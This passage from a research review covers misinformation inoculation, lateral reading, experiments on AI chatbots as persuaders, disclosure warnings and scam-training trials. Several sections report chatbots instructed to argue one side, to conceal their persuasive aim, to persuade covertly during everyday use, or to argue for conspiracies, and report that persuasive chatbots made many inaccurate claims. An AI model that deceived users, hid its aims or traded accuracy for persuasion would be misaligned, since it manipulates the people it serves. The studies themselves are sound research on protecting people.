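The Instagram experiment produced a larger gain. Van der Linden and colleagues targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 and polled some of those who had watched at least half of the 19-second video. The poll showed one invented headline and offered two answers. Among viewers, 60% identified the emotional manipulation, compared with 38% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%. The advert cost $8.25 per thousand impressions.

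Neither gap is good evidence that the video improved discernment. The poll contained no neutral headline, so it could not show whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in honest news. Only about 1% of the people approached answered, and the researchers could not assign people to groups entirely at random through Instagram's advertising system. Viewers who chose to watch half of an advert about manipulation may have been unusually interested in the subject. Such people may also have been the ones who answered five months later, and the researchers do not know whether these were the same individuals who had answered earlier. A five-month effect from a 19-second video is surprising, because most inoculation effects fade within weeks.

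Learning to recognise manipulation does not necessarily change how people behave. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) reports two advertising campaigns on Twitter, now X, aimed at followers of people who had posted misinformation. Half of the accounts were assigned to receive a 30-second video about emotional manipulation, and half a video about how children learn. In the first campaign, 0.47% of the tweets with links that each group then posted led to unreliable sites. In the second, people assigned the manipulation video posted and shared no less angry or fearful material than the others.

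The video may still have worked. To protect privacy, Twitter showed adverts to only about 30% of the accounts on a list, chosen at random, and only about a quarter of those watched. That left about 7.5% of the group who could have benefited, and the researchers did not know which ones. If the video had made those people a fifth less likely to share unreliable links, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 0.47% to about 0.46%. The researchers could also get statistically significant effects in opposite directions by comparing the hour, the day or the whole period around the adverts, so a team that tried only one of these windows might have reported that the video helped or that it did harm.

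### Prebunking written by AI

AI also makes it cheaper to write the refutations. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested AI-written refutations on 5,432 registered voters in the days before the 2024 American presidential election. The refutations answered rumours about either voter fraud or errors in voter rolls. Nine in ten participants discussed the material with a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. A control group had AI-written material on neutral subjects, such as planning when to vote. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims, and said how far they believed the claims.

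People who received the prebunking had less confidence in the rumours, immediately and when the researchers contacted 4,385 participants again after the election. They also had less confidence in rumours that their material had not covered. The article reduced belief about as much as the chatbot, at a lower cost, although so few people read the article that the experiment could have missed a small difference. The researchers did not compare AI with human writers.

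Before the election, the prebunked group also trusted the election more than the control group did. General suspicion would have lowered that trust, so it cannot explain the whole result. But the rumours were all false, so the experiment does not show how participants would have judged an accurate report of an electoral failure. Someone who had learned to dismiss every such allegation would have looked well protected. Participants needed a sense of how often such allegations turn out to be true. Researchers have found little systematic evidence of significant fraud in recent American elections, which is a good reason to doubt a new rumour at first but does not justify ignoring a court that has confirmed one.

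A chatbot may be more useful when it makes people practise. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called Forty, which argued with users about common health misconceptions and led them to work out their own replies. Each of 65 participants went through four conditions, which were a short lesson with the chatbot, one by reading, one by writing, and no training. After each condition they read a persuasive five-paragraph text that misused citations to argue against a true health claim, then rated their certainty about the claim on a 15-point scale. They held on to the true claim better after talking to Forty than after reading or writing, once the researchers had adjusted for how easily each person was swayed to begin with.

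People read the misleading text immediately after a lesson, so the experiment cannot show how long the protection lasts. It also rewarded people for not changing their minds, because every claim was true and every text against it was misleading. Stubbornness would therefore have worked as well as good judgement. To distinguish the two, the researchers would need to include some false claims and some texts that give sound reasons for abandoning them.

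### Leaving the page

Inoculation trains people to examine a message more closely. Lateral reading trains them to open other tabs when they reach an unfamiliar website and find out who is behind it before spending time on what it says. Researchers at Stanford University developed lessons in this method after watching how professional fact-checkers work.

A well-designed website called the Winter Health Institute might claim, with accurate citations, that a supplement prevents colds. A student who has learned to examine the page itself might check its spelling, layout and references, and be impressed by all three. A student who reads laterally would search for the institute's name and might learn from a newspaper that the company selling the supplement funds it. This does not settle whether the supplement works, but the student now knows to judge the claim like those of other supplement sellers.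 The newspaper's report would be the same even if AI had improved the website's prose and design.

Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested lateral reading in ordinary classes across an American school district. Teachers gave six 50-minute lessons as part of a high-school government course. The researchers tested 499 students before and after, some from classes that had the lessons and some from matched classes that did not. Students who had the lessons improved more at judging the credibility of online material. This is stronger evidence for everyday use than a headline-rating task would give, because students could search the open internet and their usual teachers taught the lessons. But the researchers matched classes rather than randomly assigning individual students, so other differences between the classes could account for some of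 the gain.

A higher score could also come partly from general suspicion. To rule that out, a test needs both trustworthy and disguised sites, scored separately. Some of the trustworthy sites should be hard to verify, such as those of a new charity or a small local newspaper, which may have left few traces elsewhere. A student who treats an empty search as proof of dishonesty would reject these sites. The meaning of an empty search depends on the kind of site. A large bank with no trace outside its own website is almost certainly fake, but having no trace elsewhere is quite normal for a village choir.

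Lateral reading teaches something close to channel plausibility, but not all of it. It helps readers find out who runs a website, not whether their bank would text them a link. If a fraudster uses the bank's name, searching for it turns up the real bank and its good reputation, which could reassure a customer who never checks whether the bank sent the text. The customer still needs to check with the bank through a second channel.

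A search result is only as reliable as its source. Someone can have a chatbot fill a dozen websites with praise for the Winter Health Institute, and a student should count them all as one source. Teachers of lateral reading therefore also have to teach students to choose which results to open, and to prefer organisations that would lose something by being wrong.

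## Experiments in which the persuader is an AI

Unlike a static web page, a chatbot can respond to whatever a student finds by looking elsewhere, and it can keep producing new reasons for as long as someone will read them. Several research teams have instructed chatbots to change people's minds, and some have begun to test ways of protecting people from such chatbots.

### How far chatbots move people

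*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these projects. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved participants about 9 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.

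The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them information. The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, and supplying facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

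Claims also became less accurate as chatbots made more of them. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, chatbots made 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The errors seem to have been a by-product, because one model made more false claims when told to make things up but did not persuade more people.

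A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders. Among them were 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a £1,000 prize. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and AI moved people by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, AI raised about three times as much extra money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

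The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied covert persuasion by a chatbot during everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This changed support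 for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which changed support by 21 points.

Four in ten people in the covert chatbot's group never saw it mention basic income. When it did, the relevant sentences typically came to 54 words, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. People rated the open chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot that talked about autumn, but it still changed their minds, so recognising an attempt at persuasion is evidently not enough to resist it.

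### Thirty-seven claims in fourteen minutes

The conversations in the 2026 contest with experts typically lasted 14 minutes. At 37 claims per conversation, that is one claim every 23 seconds, and participants also had to read everything else and write their replies. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking all 37 would take 74 minutes.

Judging each claim from memory would be faster, but the reader needs a separate base rate for each one. Suppose a chatbot arguing against rent control says new building fell by 40% in one city, repairs fell by half in another, and landlords in a third sold a fifth of their flats. Few people know even roughly how often rent control has such effects, and the next claim arrives before they can think about it.

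Someone who expects seven mistakes among a chatbot's 22 claims still can't tell which seven are wrong, so an overall accuracy figure helps no more than a single base rate for a whole inbox. Participants in the contest with experts did not spot the mistakes by instinct either. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

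A reader can avoid this by judging the case as a whole. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. A participant who knew this, and knew that chatbots can argue impressively for either side, would have had no reason to treat an impressive case as evidence, because its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, as with the supplement company's ten favourable studies. This approach needs only one judgement rather than 37, but it works only if people know that the chatbot is arguing for a side.

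### What an AI label leaves out

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o supporting a policy that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Of those told that it was by AI, 94.6% believed the label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and the differences between the three groups were about a point or less, which could easily be due to chance.

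*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an AI label with a fuller disclosure, just before a European Union rule began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with AI. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults all talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the campaign's position (100-point scale) |
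|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. The fuller disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a stated position, to use facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. People who read these instructions argued back more, and their views shifted half as much. The researchers disclosed all three instructions together, so their experiment cannot show which one mattered, and the instruction to hide the aim might make anyone suspicious.

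As with scam texts, knowing that AI wrote a message is weak evidence for or against its claims. Readers can judge its selection of facts much better if they know the writer was instructed to support one side.

### A warning about motive

People rarely get to read a chatbot's instructions, so *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a general warning that could precede any conversation. Participants read that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can sound confident and persuasive without being accurate or balanced. They also read that these models can make honest mistakes, can have motives other than giving accurate information, can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively to favour one side. A control group read no warning.

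Participants then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot that argued against their opinion. For people near the middle of the scale, the researchers picked the chatbot's side at random. The two experiments had 3,208 American participants in total.

- In Study 1, 1,992 people discussed whether to allow denser housing with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome combined four questions about housing with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation.
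- In Study 2, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, on subjects from the minimum wage to the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. A third group in this study read the general warning and also learned whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree with the question.

| Study | Warning | Reduction in attitude change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4.1) | General | 1.81 | 0.74 to 2.89 |
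| 2 (Grok 4.5) | General | 3.23 | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 2 (Grok 4.5) | General, plus the AI's specific aim | 3.50 | 0.06 to 6.93 |
| Both, pooled | All warnings | 2.06 | 0.73 to 3.40 |

The pooled reduction was 48.1% of the change in the control group (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced the change by 45.9%.

Telling people the AI's specific aim made no clear difference, although Study 2 was too small to rule out a difference of a few points. This need not conflict with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result. They compared their disclosure with a label that gave no hint of a motive, whereas Orchinik and Rand's general warning had already told people that a chatbot might have one. Once people are looking for a motive, they can probably tell from the conversation which side the chatbot is arguing for.

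### Half, or two points out of eight?

The control groups' attitudes moved by 8.42 points on average, so a warning that removes 2.06 of those points seems to have cut persuasion by 24%, not 48%. The two pooled figures differ because the averages behind them weight the same experiments differently. Two invented studies, one large and precise and the other small and noisy, show how this can happen.

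| | Change without warning | Change with warning | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise study | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Noisy study | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |

Analysts pooling studies give more weight to precise ones, as long as the results differ by no more than chance would explain. The pooled difference here would therefore be just over 2 points, and the pooled reduction just under 50%. But the changes without a warning, 4 and 13 points, are too far apart to be estimates of the same effect, so the usual method weights the studies almost equally and gives an average of about 8.5. Dividing the pooled difference of 2 by this average suggests a reduction of about a quarter, which is smaller than the reduction in either study.

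Orchinik and Rand's control groups seem to have varied in this way, since the 95% interval for their average change runs from 0.5 to 16.3 points. To avoid the mismatch, the researchers calculated a percentage for each combination of warning and topic or style of argument, then pooled the 32 percentages.

Their method also has a weakness, because Study 2 had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning. If the people in a control group happened to change their minds a lot, the warning would appear to have prevented more persuasion than it did. The percentage reduction would also look more precise, because it would be a share of a larger number, so it would count for more in the average. The real reduction may therefore be somewhat less than half.

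On the other hand, some of the change in the control groups was probably not persuasion. People who give an unusually extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, and the chatbot always argued against extreme answers. If so, the percentage understates the share of real persuasion that the warning prevented. Neither problem casts doubt on the comparison between people who saw a warning and people who did not, which shows a reduction of around 2 to 3 points.

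Trust in AI in general fell by 0.83 points more on a 100-point scale among people who received the warning than in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion. But every chatbot in their experiments argued for one side, so a participant who decided to ignore all chatbots would have looked perfectly protected. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical, and how they affect persuasion for good causes.

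### Playing the part of a chatbot

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a longer lesson against several kinds of persuasion. In LLMimic, a game that takes about 15 minutes, players go through the stages of a chatbot's training by predicting the next word in a text, copying example answers, and choosing the better of two replies to earn a reward. They also write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how chatbots use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

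The 274 participants then each talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money out of them by any means and for no particular cause, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels. No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked participants to behave as if it would.

Players had 42% lower odds of being persuaded than the control group. If half the control group had been persuaded, for example, 37% of the players would have been. The result only just reached statistical significance, with an interval from 4% to 65% lower odds. The share of people persuaded fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues conclude that the game builds a general resistance to persuasion, whether manipulative or legitimate. They regard this as a possible limitation because it could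 also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

There were also some hints of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot that asked for money for nothing ($43 against $61). However, the game changed who agreed to pay, so these comparisons are not between similar people. Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the control group did, but this is a judgement about its manner and may not mean that they chose better hotels.

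The game raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but neither those scores nor trust in AI predicted who would resist persuasion. Practice in writing persuasive messages may be what helped, since it would remind people that a chatbot can have an aim, but the experiment did not test the parts of the game separately.

### Less trust in AI, but the same beliefs

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, found the reverse of Orchinik and Rand's pattern. In two experiments with 1,223 people in total, participants read a misleading AI-generated article, which influenced their reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. Some participants first received an inoculation that lowered their trust in AI-generated information, as intended, but the article influenced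 their reasoning about as much as it did without the inoculation. A simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect either.

Trust in AI can evidently change separately from belief in a particular AI's claims. A person may agree that chatbots are unreliable and still absorb what an article says, much as Kahneman and Tversky's participants lost confidence in a weak source without making more use of the base rate. Spearing and colleagues inoculated people against AI text in general, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants heard that a chatbot may have a motive and then immediately argued with one. A conversation also lets people act on a warning by answering back, which they can't do with an article.

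Correcting the article's claims afterwards did reduce its influence, and combining correction with inoculation eliminated it. Readers may therefore need information about the claim itself as well as a reason to distrust its source.

### When the chatbot is right

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how a warning about political bias affects persuasion by a chatbot instructed to be truthful. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Beforehand, some were told that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added details about the politics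 of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

| Before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| No information | 1.20 |
| Milder warning of bias | 0.93 |
| Stronger warning of bias | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the correction of the mistaken belief by 28%. Without a warning, 34% of people abandoned the belief or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22% of those who read the stronger warning. People who read the stronger warning stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

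Democrats and Republicans read opposite descriptions of the same chatbot, so the warnings could not have helped anyone tell a good argument from a bad one. They made people hold on to mistaken beliefs. The warnings cut truthful persuasion by 28%, less than the 48% cut that Orchinik and Rand found for one-sided persuasion. But the two experiments used different warnings, topics and measures, so the difference is not evidence of discernment.

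AI labels may also make honest messages a little less effective. In an experiment with 554 people in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), conversations with a chatbot weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more if people thought they were talking to a human. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of AI in health communication, summarises that comparison. But in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a chatbot used facts and evidence to argue against 955 people's conspiracy theories or other unfounded beliefs, and it did equally well whether the researchers had introduced it as an AI or as a human expert.

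A general warning does more harm the more often chatbots are honest, as with the invented warning course on scams. If 19 in 20 conversations corrected people's mistakes, the rest misled people, and a warning made every conversation equally less persuasive, the warning would be worthwhile only if misleading someone did more than 19 times as much harm as correcting someone did good.

A disclosure like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's avoids most of this drawback, because it appears only on chatbots instructed to persuade. It resembles a base rate for one kind of message, while the general warning resembles a single rate for all messages. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that the disclosure depends on what the chatbot's operator chooses to report, and a fraudster would report nothing. It also halves the effect of an accurate campaign, such as one for a vaccine that works.

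### Half of the reasoning

These treatments mostly teach people to give a chatbot's message a likelihood ratio closer to 1, and none teaches them to estimate the prior odds.

A reader who only discounts a message keeps any mistaken beliefs they started with, as many of DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants did. Reasoning from prior plausibility would have meant asking how often past tax cuts had raised enough revenue to pay for themselves. The answer would have brought many of them closer to the economists' view before the chatbot made its case, and a warning about bias would then have done less harm.

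Stating an opinion in advance does not seem to be enough to protect people from persuasion. In most of these experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy or a belief before the conversation, and the control groups still changed their views considerably. But nobody asked them what share of similar claims had turned out to be true. Many of the questions were also partly about values. A base rate cannot settle whether a country should have the death penalty, although it could help a reader judge a chatbot's claim that the death penalty deters murder.

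*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that prior knowledge did help people. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. Advisers were more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if participants had been confident of their first answer, but about equally persuasive either way if participants had been unsure. A reader who has no idea how likely a claim is may therefore gain little from comparing it with what they already believe.

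Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn how much to trust a particular adviser. Some participants talked to a chatbot that was always right, and others to one that was always wrong. When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two chatbots were equally persuasive. Participants relied heavily on the chatbots from the start and became warier only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

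Here people learned a base rate from experience, and they learned to discriminate, since they went on trusting the chatbot that deserved it. But after a conversation about housing or taxes, nobody tells people the correct answer. A course could give this feedback by having people argue with several chatbots, some accurate and some not, and showing them the results each time. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes a similar course, in which students see AI's mistakes at first hand and practise deciding whether to accept an answer, verify it or ask an expert. Komissarov acknowledges that nobody has yet rigorously tested whether it works.

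## Trials of scam training for the public

Researchers have tested lessons about fraud more thoroughly than lessons about AI's mistakes. The simplest lessons list the signs of a scam. Others let people practise on examples, and a phone game in Uganda had players rehearse how to respond to a fraudster's call. The lessons differ in how much they draw on prior plausibility. Only some of the trials checked whether people could still recognise a genuine message afterwards.

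### Tips in Kenya

Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, tested the kind of advice banks and phone companies usually give. They showed 1,000 Kenyans twelve text messages that had circulated in the country. Eight were scams and four were official messages, all chosen because they were hard to classify. After the first six messages, a random half of the participants saw an animated graphic of tips that took about a minute to read. The tips warned about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for private information such as a PIN.

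In the last six messages, people who had not seen the tips recognised 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. People who had seen them recognised 8 percentage points more of the scams and 9 points fewer of the genuine messages. From these averages, discernment (d′) works out at 1.05 without the tips and 1.04 with them, while c falls from 0.03 to −0.22, which is almost the same effect as the invented warning course had.

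The share of correct answers still rose by about 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. It rose only because two-thirds of the test messages were scams. With equal numbers of scams and genuine messages, accuracy would have fallen slightly. Paying participants for correct answers made no difference.

The tips failed partly because genuine messages can also contain the warning signs. At least one sign appeared in seven of the eight scams, but also in two of the four genuine messages, so finding a sign had a likelihood ratio of only 1.75 (88% against 50%) as evidence of a scam. Someone who rejected every message with a sign would have had a d′ of 1.15, barely better than people managed without tips.

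Participants did not apply the tips that strictly. They also got better at catching scams without a sign, which suggests that they had become more suspicious in general, although the test included only one such scam. They misjudged genuine messages more often only when those messages contained a sign. The researchers were surprised to find urgent wording, capital letters and shortened links in several real messages from banks and from Safaricom, the company behind the mobile money service M-Pesa, which lets people keep and send money through a phone account. If honest senders avoided these habits, the same tips would work better.

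Of the four signs, a request for private information comes closest to a check on prior plausibility, because it prompts people to consider what a genuine sender would ask for. Participants could not use much other knowledge, because the researchers had removed the context from the messages.

### Seven warning signs in Nigeria

A longer lesson did no better. In *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) invited 780 people, most of them small business owners, to a laboratory in Zaria, northern Nigeria, and randomly divided them into four equal groups. One group had no lesson, and another read a general warning about fraud. A third learned seven signs of fraud, wrote them down from memory and then heard them again to fill in what they had missed. The fourth did the same with an example of each sign, in a lesson lasting up to 25 minutes. Everyone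 then judged 20 invented messages and calls, half of them fraudulent.

None of the lessons improved overall accuracy. Compared with people who had no lesson, those who had the longest one caught 3.2 percentage points more of the frauds but recognised 4.9 points fewer of the genuine messages, a relative drop of about 8%. The gain on frauds could easily be chance, and the loss on genuine messages was only borderline significant. The researchers calculated that the experiment was too small to detect effects of this size reliably, but the changes are in the same directions as in Kenya.

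Several of the seven signs are close to judgements of prior plausibility, such as an offer that seems too good to be true, contact for no obvious reason, and a caller who claims to be from the government and asks for money. Yet the genuine examples in the test included a text about a chance to win something, an email offering cash and a call about a government loan scheme. To use a sign like "too good to be true" well, people need some idea of how often honest senders make such offers, and the lesson did not teach that.

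Four weeks later, the three trained groups got 15% to 17% more answers right than the others on questions about the signs of fraud, so a quiz alone would have made the lessons look successful. Those who had learned the seven signs, with or without examples, were also 3% to 5% more confident in their judgements, although their judgements were no better. Tips had made the Kenyan participants more confident too. Lessons like this may therefore lead people who check messages only when in doubt to check less often.

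The lessons did not put people off digital finance. People who learned the seven signs without examples trusted it about 0.2 standard deviations more than the untrained group did, and said they were more likely to use a bank in future. This could help honest businesses, but more trust without better discernment could also help fraudsters.

### A code that proves who is writing

Byrne and colleagues also tried to make genuine messages easier to recognise. At the end of the session, each participant received or chose a five-digit code, and staff explained that the researchers would use it to prove that their future messages were genuine. Three weeks later, everyone received a text asking them to reply with the month and year of their birth. A random half of the texts contained the recipient's code.

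If the real sender always includes a code that fraudsters don't know, a message without it is almost certainly fake, however well written. The code is therefore much better evidence than good spelling. In practice, about 25% of people sent their birth date in reply to a text without the code, compared with 28% when the text contained it, a difference that could be due to chance. About 30% of people who had chosen their own code answered a text that lacked it, compared with 20% of those who had received a random one.

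The researchers had hoped that the code would encourage people to reply. The replies to texts without the code matter more for preventing fraud, because they came from people who failed to notice that it was missing. The test was gentle because participants had recently met the researchers and had good reason to expect a message. Most people who did not reply said they had been busy or had forgotten. A bank that introduced such a code would have to teach customers to notice when it is missing, which is harder than noticing a suspicious link.

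### Investment pitches and a reminder

Tips can improve discernment when the signs they teach are rare in genuine offers. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, surveyed 1,976 American adults. A random third watched a three-minute video about five investment fraud tactics, another third read the same information, and the rest had no lesson. The tactics were promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming that many others had already invested, creating urgency, and offering a gift or discount to make people feel obliged.

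Participants then rated how likely they would be to take up each of three investments, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely likely). The researchers had adapted two of the pitches from real frauds and copied the third from a large brokerage firm.

| Lesson | Fraudulent pitches | Genuine pitch | Preference for the genuine pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 5.14 | −0.27 |
| Text | 3.03 | 4.51 | 1.48 |
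| Video | 3.21 | 4.80 | 1.59 |

People who had no lesson liked the fraudulent pitches slightly better than the genuine one, while people who had either lesson preferred the genuine one. The lessons also made people somewhat less willing to take up the genuine investment, but they reduced willingness to invest in the frauds much more. Participants who had a lesson put the chance of losing money if they invested at about 55% for the fraudulent pitches, compared with 29% among those without one. For the genuine pitch, the figures were about 36% and 32%.

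People can judge a promise of huge returns by its prior plausibility, since few honest investments pay them. The other four tactics are ways of persuading, and a fraudster could drop them more easily than the promise of unusual profit, which attracts victims.

The test also suited the training, because the fraudulent pitches contained several of the five tactics and the only genuine pitch came from an established firm. In Kenya, half of the genuine messages contained the signs that the tips warned about. Burke and colleagues' results might have been closer to the Kenyan ones if their test had included an honest company offering a limited-time discount.

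Six months later, people who had seen the video or the text once were no better at spotting fraudulent pitches than people who had no lesson. But the researchers had sent a random half of the trained participants a reminder after three months, in the format they had not yet seen. This group was still less willing than the untrained group to invest in frauds, and just as willing to make genuine investments. They had also kept more of what they learned. According to the USC Schaeffer Center, a policy research centre in California, they were nine percentage points more likely than the untrained group to answer all five questions in a knowledge test correctly.

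The lessons helped people with more financial knowledge most. Among those with less, reading the text once seems to have done harm, because six months later they thought losing money to fraud was less likely than untrained people did. In Kenya, too, tips worked better for people who had continued their education after secondary school. Written advice may therefore be least helpful to people who have the most trouble judging financial offers.

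### Examples with feedback

Seeing examples does not teach people much by itself. In Nigeria, participants became slightly less accurate as they worked through the 20 messages. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a trial that added feedback. Robb and Wendel (2021) randomly assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four short online courses. One course showed participants emails that appeared to come from organisations such as the Social Security Administration, the American state pension agency. Participants could inspect the sender and click on links before deciding whether each email was genuine. They then learned the answer and received tips on what to look for next time. The other three courses consisted only of reading material. One covered the signs of impersonation, another contained the agency's existing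 warnings, and the third, used as a comparison, was about internet addiction.

In a test some days later, only the people who had practised were better at recognising scams. The practice took less than five minutes, and Robb and Wendel found that it did not reduce trust in real messages. The practice also helped people spot fraudsters posing as Amazon, so they had learned more than facts about one agency.

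The benefit did not carry over to letters or text messages, however, and it faded with time. It may not have carried over because the feedback taught lessons specific to email. For example, one of the fake emails came from socialsecurity.org, whereas the agency's real website is ssa.gov. Checking the address is a form of channel plausibility, but letters and texts have no email address to check, so recipients need to know something else about how the agency makes contact.

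Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) modelled the experiment in *Spot the Scam* on Robb and Wendel's and got a very different result. They recruited 106 younger adults, mostly students, and 108 older adults, whose average age was 70. Everyone judged 24 emails before the lesson and 24 new ones straight after it, and half of each set were scams.

One group read about common signs of a scam, such as a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency, a link to click and a request for sensitive information. An interactive group read the same list, typed out the signs, and then had to click on two of them in each of three scam emails. A control group had no lesson. When tested after the other groups' lessons, it recognised 67% of the scams and 63% of the genuine emails. The table compares the trained groups with the control group and adds the results from Kenya and Nigeria.

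| Lesson | Scams recognised, change in percentage points | Genuine messages recognised, change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya: tips | +8 | −9 |
| Nigeria: seven signs with examples | +3 (may be chance) | −5 (borderline) |
| Alberts and colleagues: reading about signs | +13 | −9 |
| Alberts and colleagues: finding signs in scam emails | +14 | −17 |

The interactive group recognised only 46% of the genuine emails, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Neither lesson changed discernment, but both increased suspicion in younger and older adults alike. Both groups also became more confident in their answers.

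The difference is probably due to the practice material. Robb and Wendel's participants practised on both genuine emails and scams, and found out when they had wrongly rejected a genuine one. The interactive group in Alberts and colleagues' experiment practised only on scams, and had to find something wrong with each. That is good practice at finding faults, but a genuine email that contains a link and asks for a quick reply has similar faults. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the delay before the test, so only a direct comparison could show how much the genuine examples matter.

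Participants in Alberts and colleagues' experiment were more accurate about emails that they found personally relevant, although the researchers had predicted that relevance would make scams harder to detect. This may be because people know more about what to expect from organisations they deal with. None of the lessons taught participants to use that knowledge.

### Ignoring a doubtful message or checking it

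Alberts and colleagues suggest that greater caution may protect people even if their discernment does not improve. Whether it does depends on what people do with messages they doubt. The table applies their results to 1,000 emails, of which 50 are scams, using the invented costs from the bank alert example (£2,000 for obeying a scam, £100 for ignoring a genuine message and £2 for ringing the supposed sender). It assumes people obey every email they believe.

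| What people do with an email they doubt | Total cost without a lesson | Total cost after the interactive lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | about £68,000 | about £70,000 |
| Ring the supposed sender | about £34,000 | about £20,000 |

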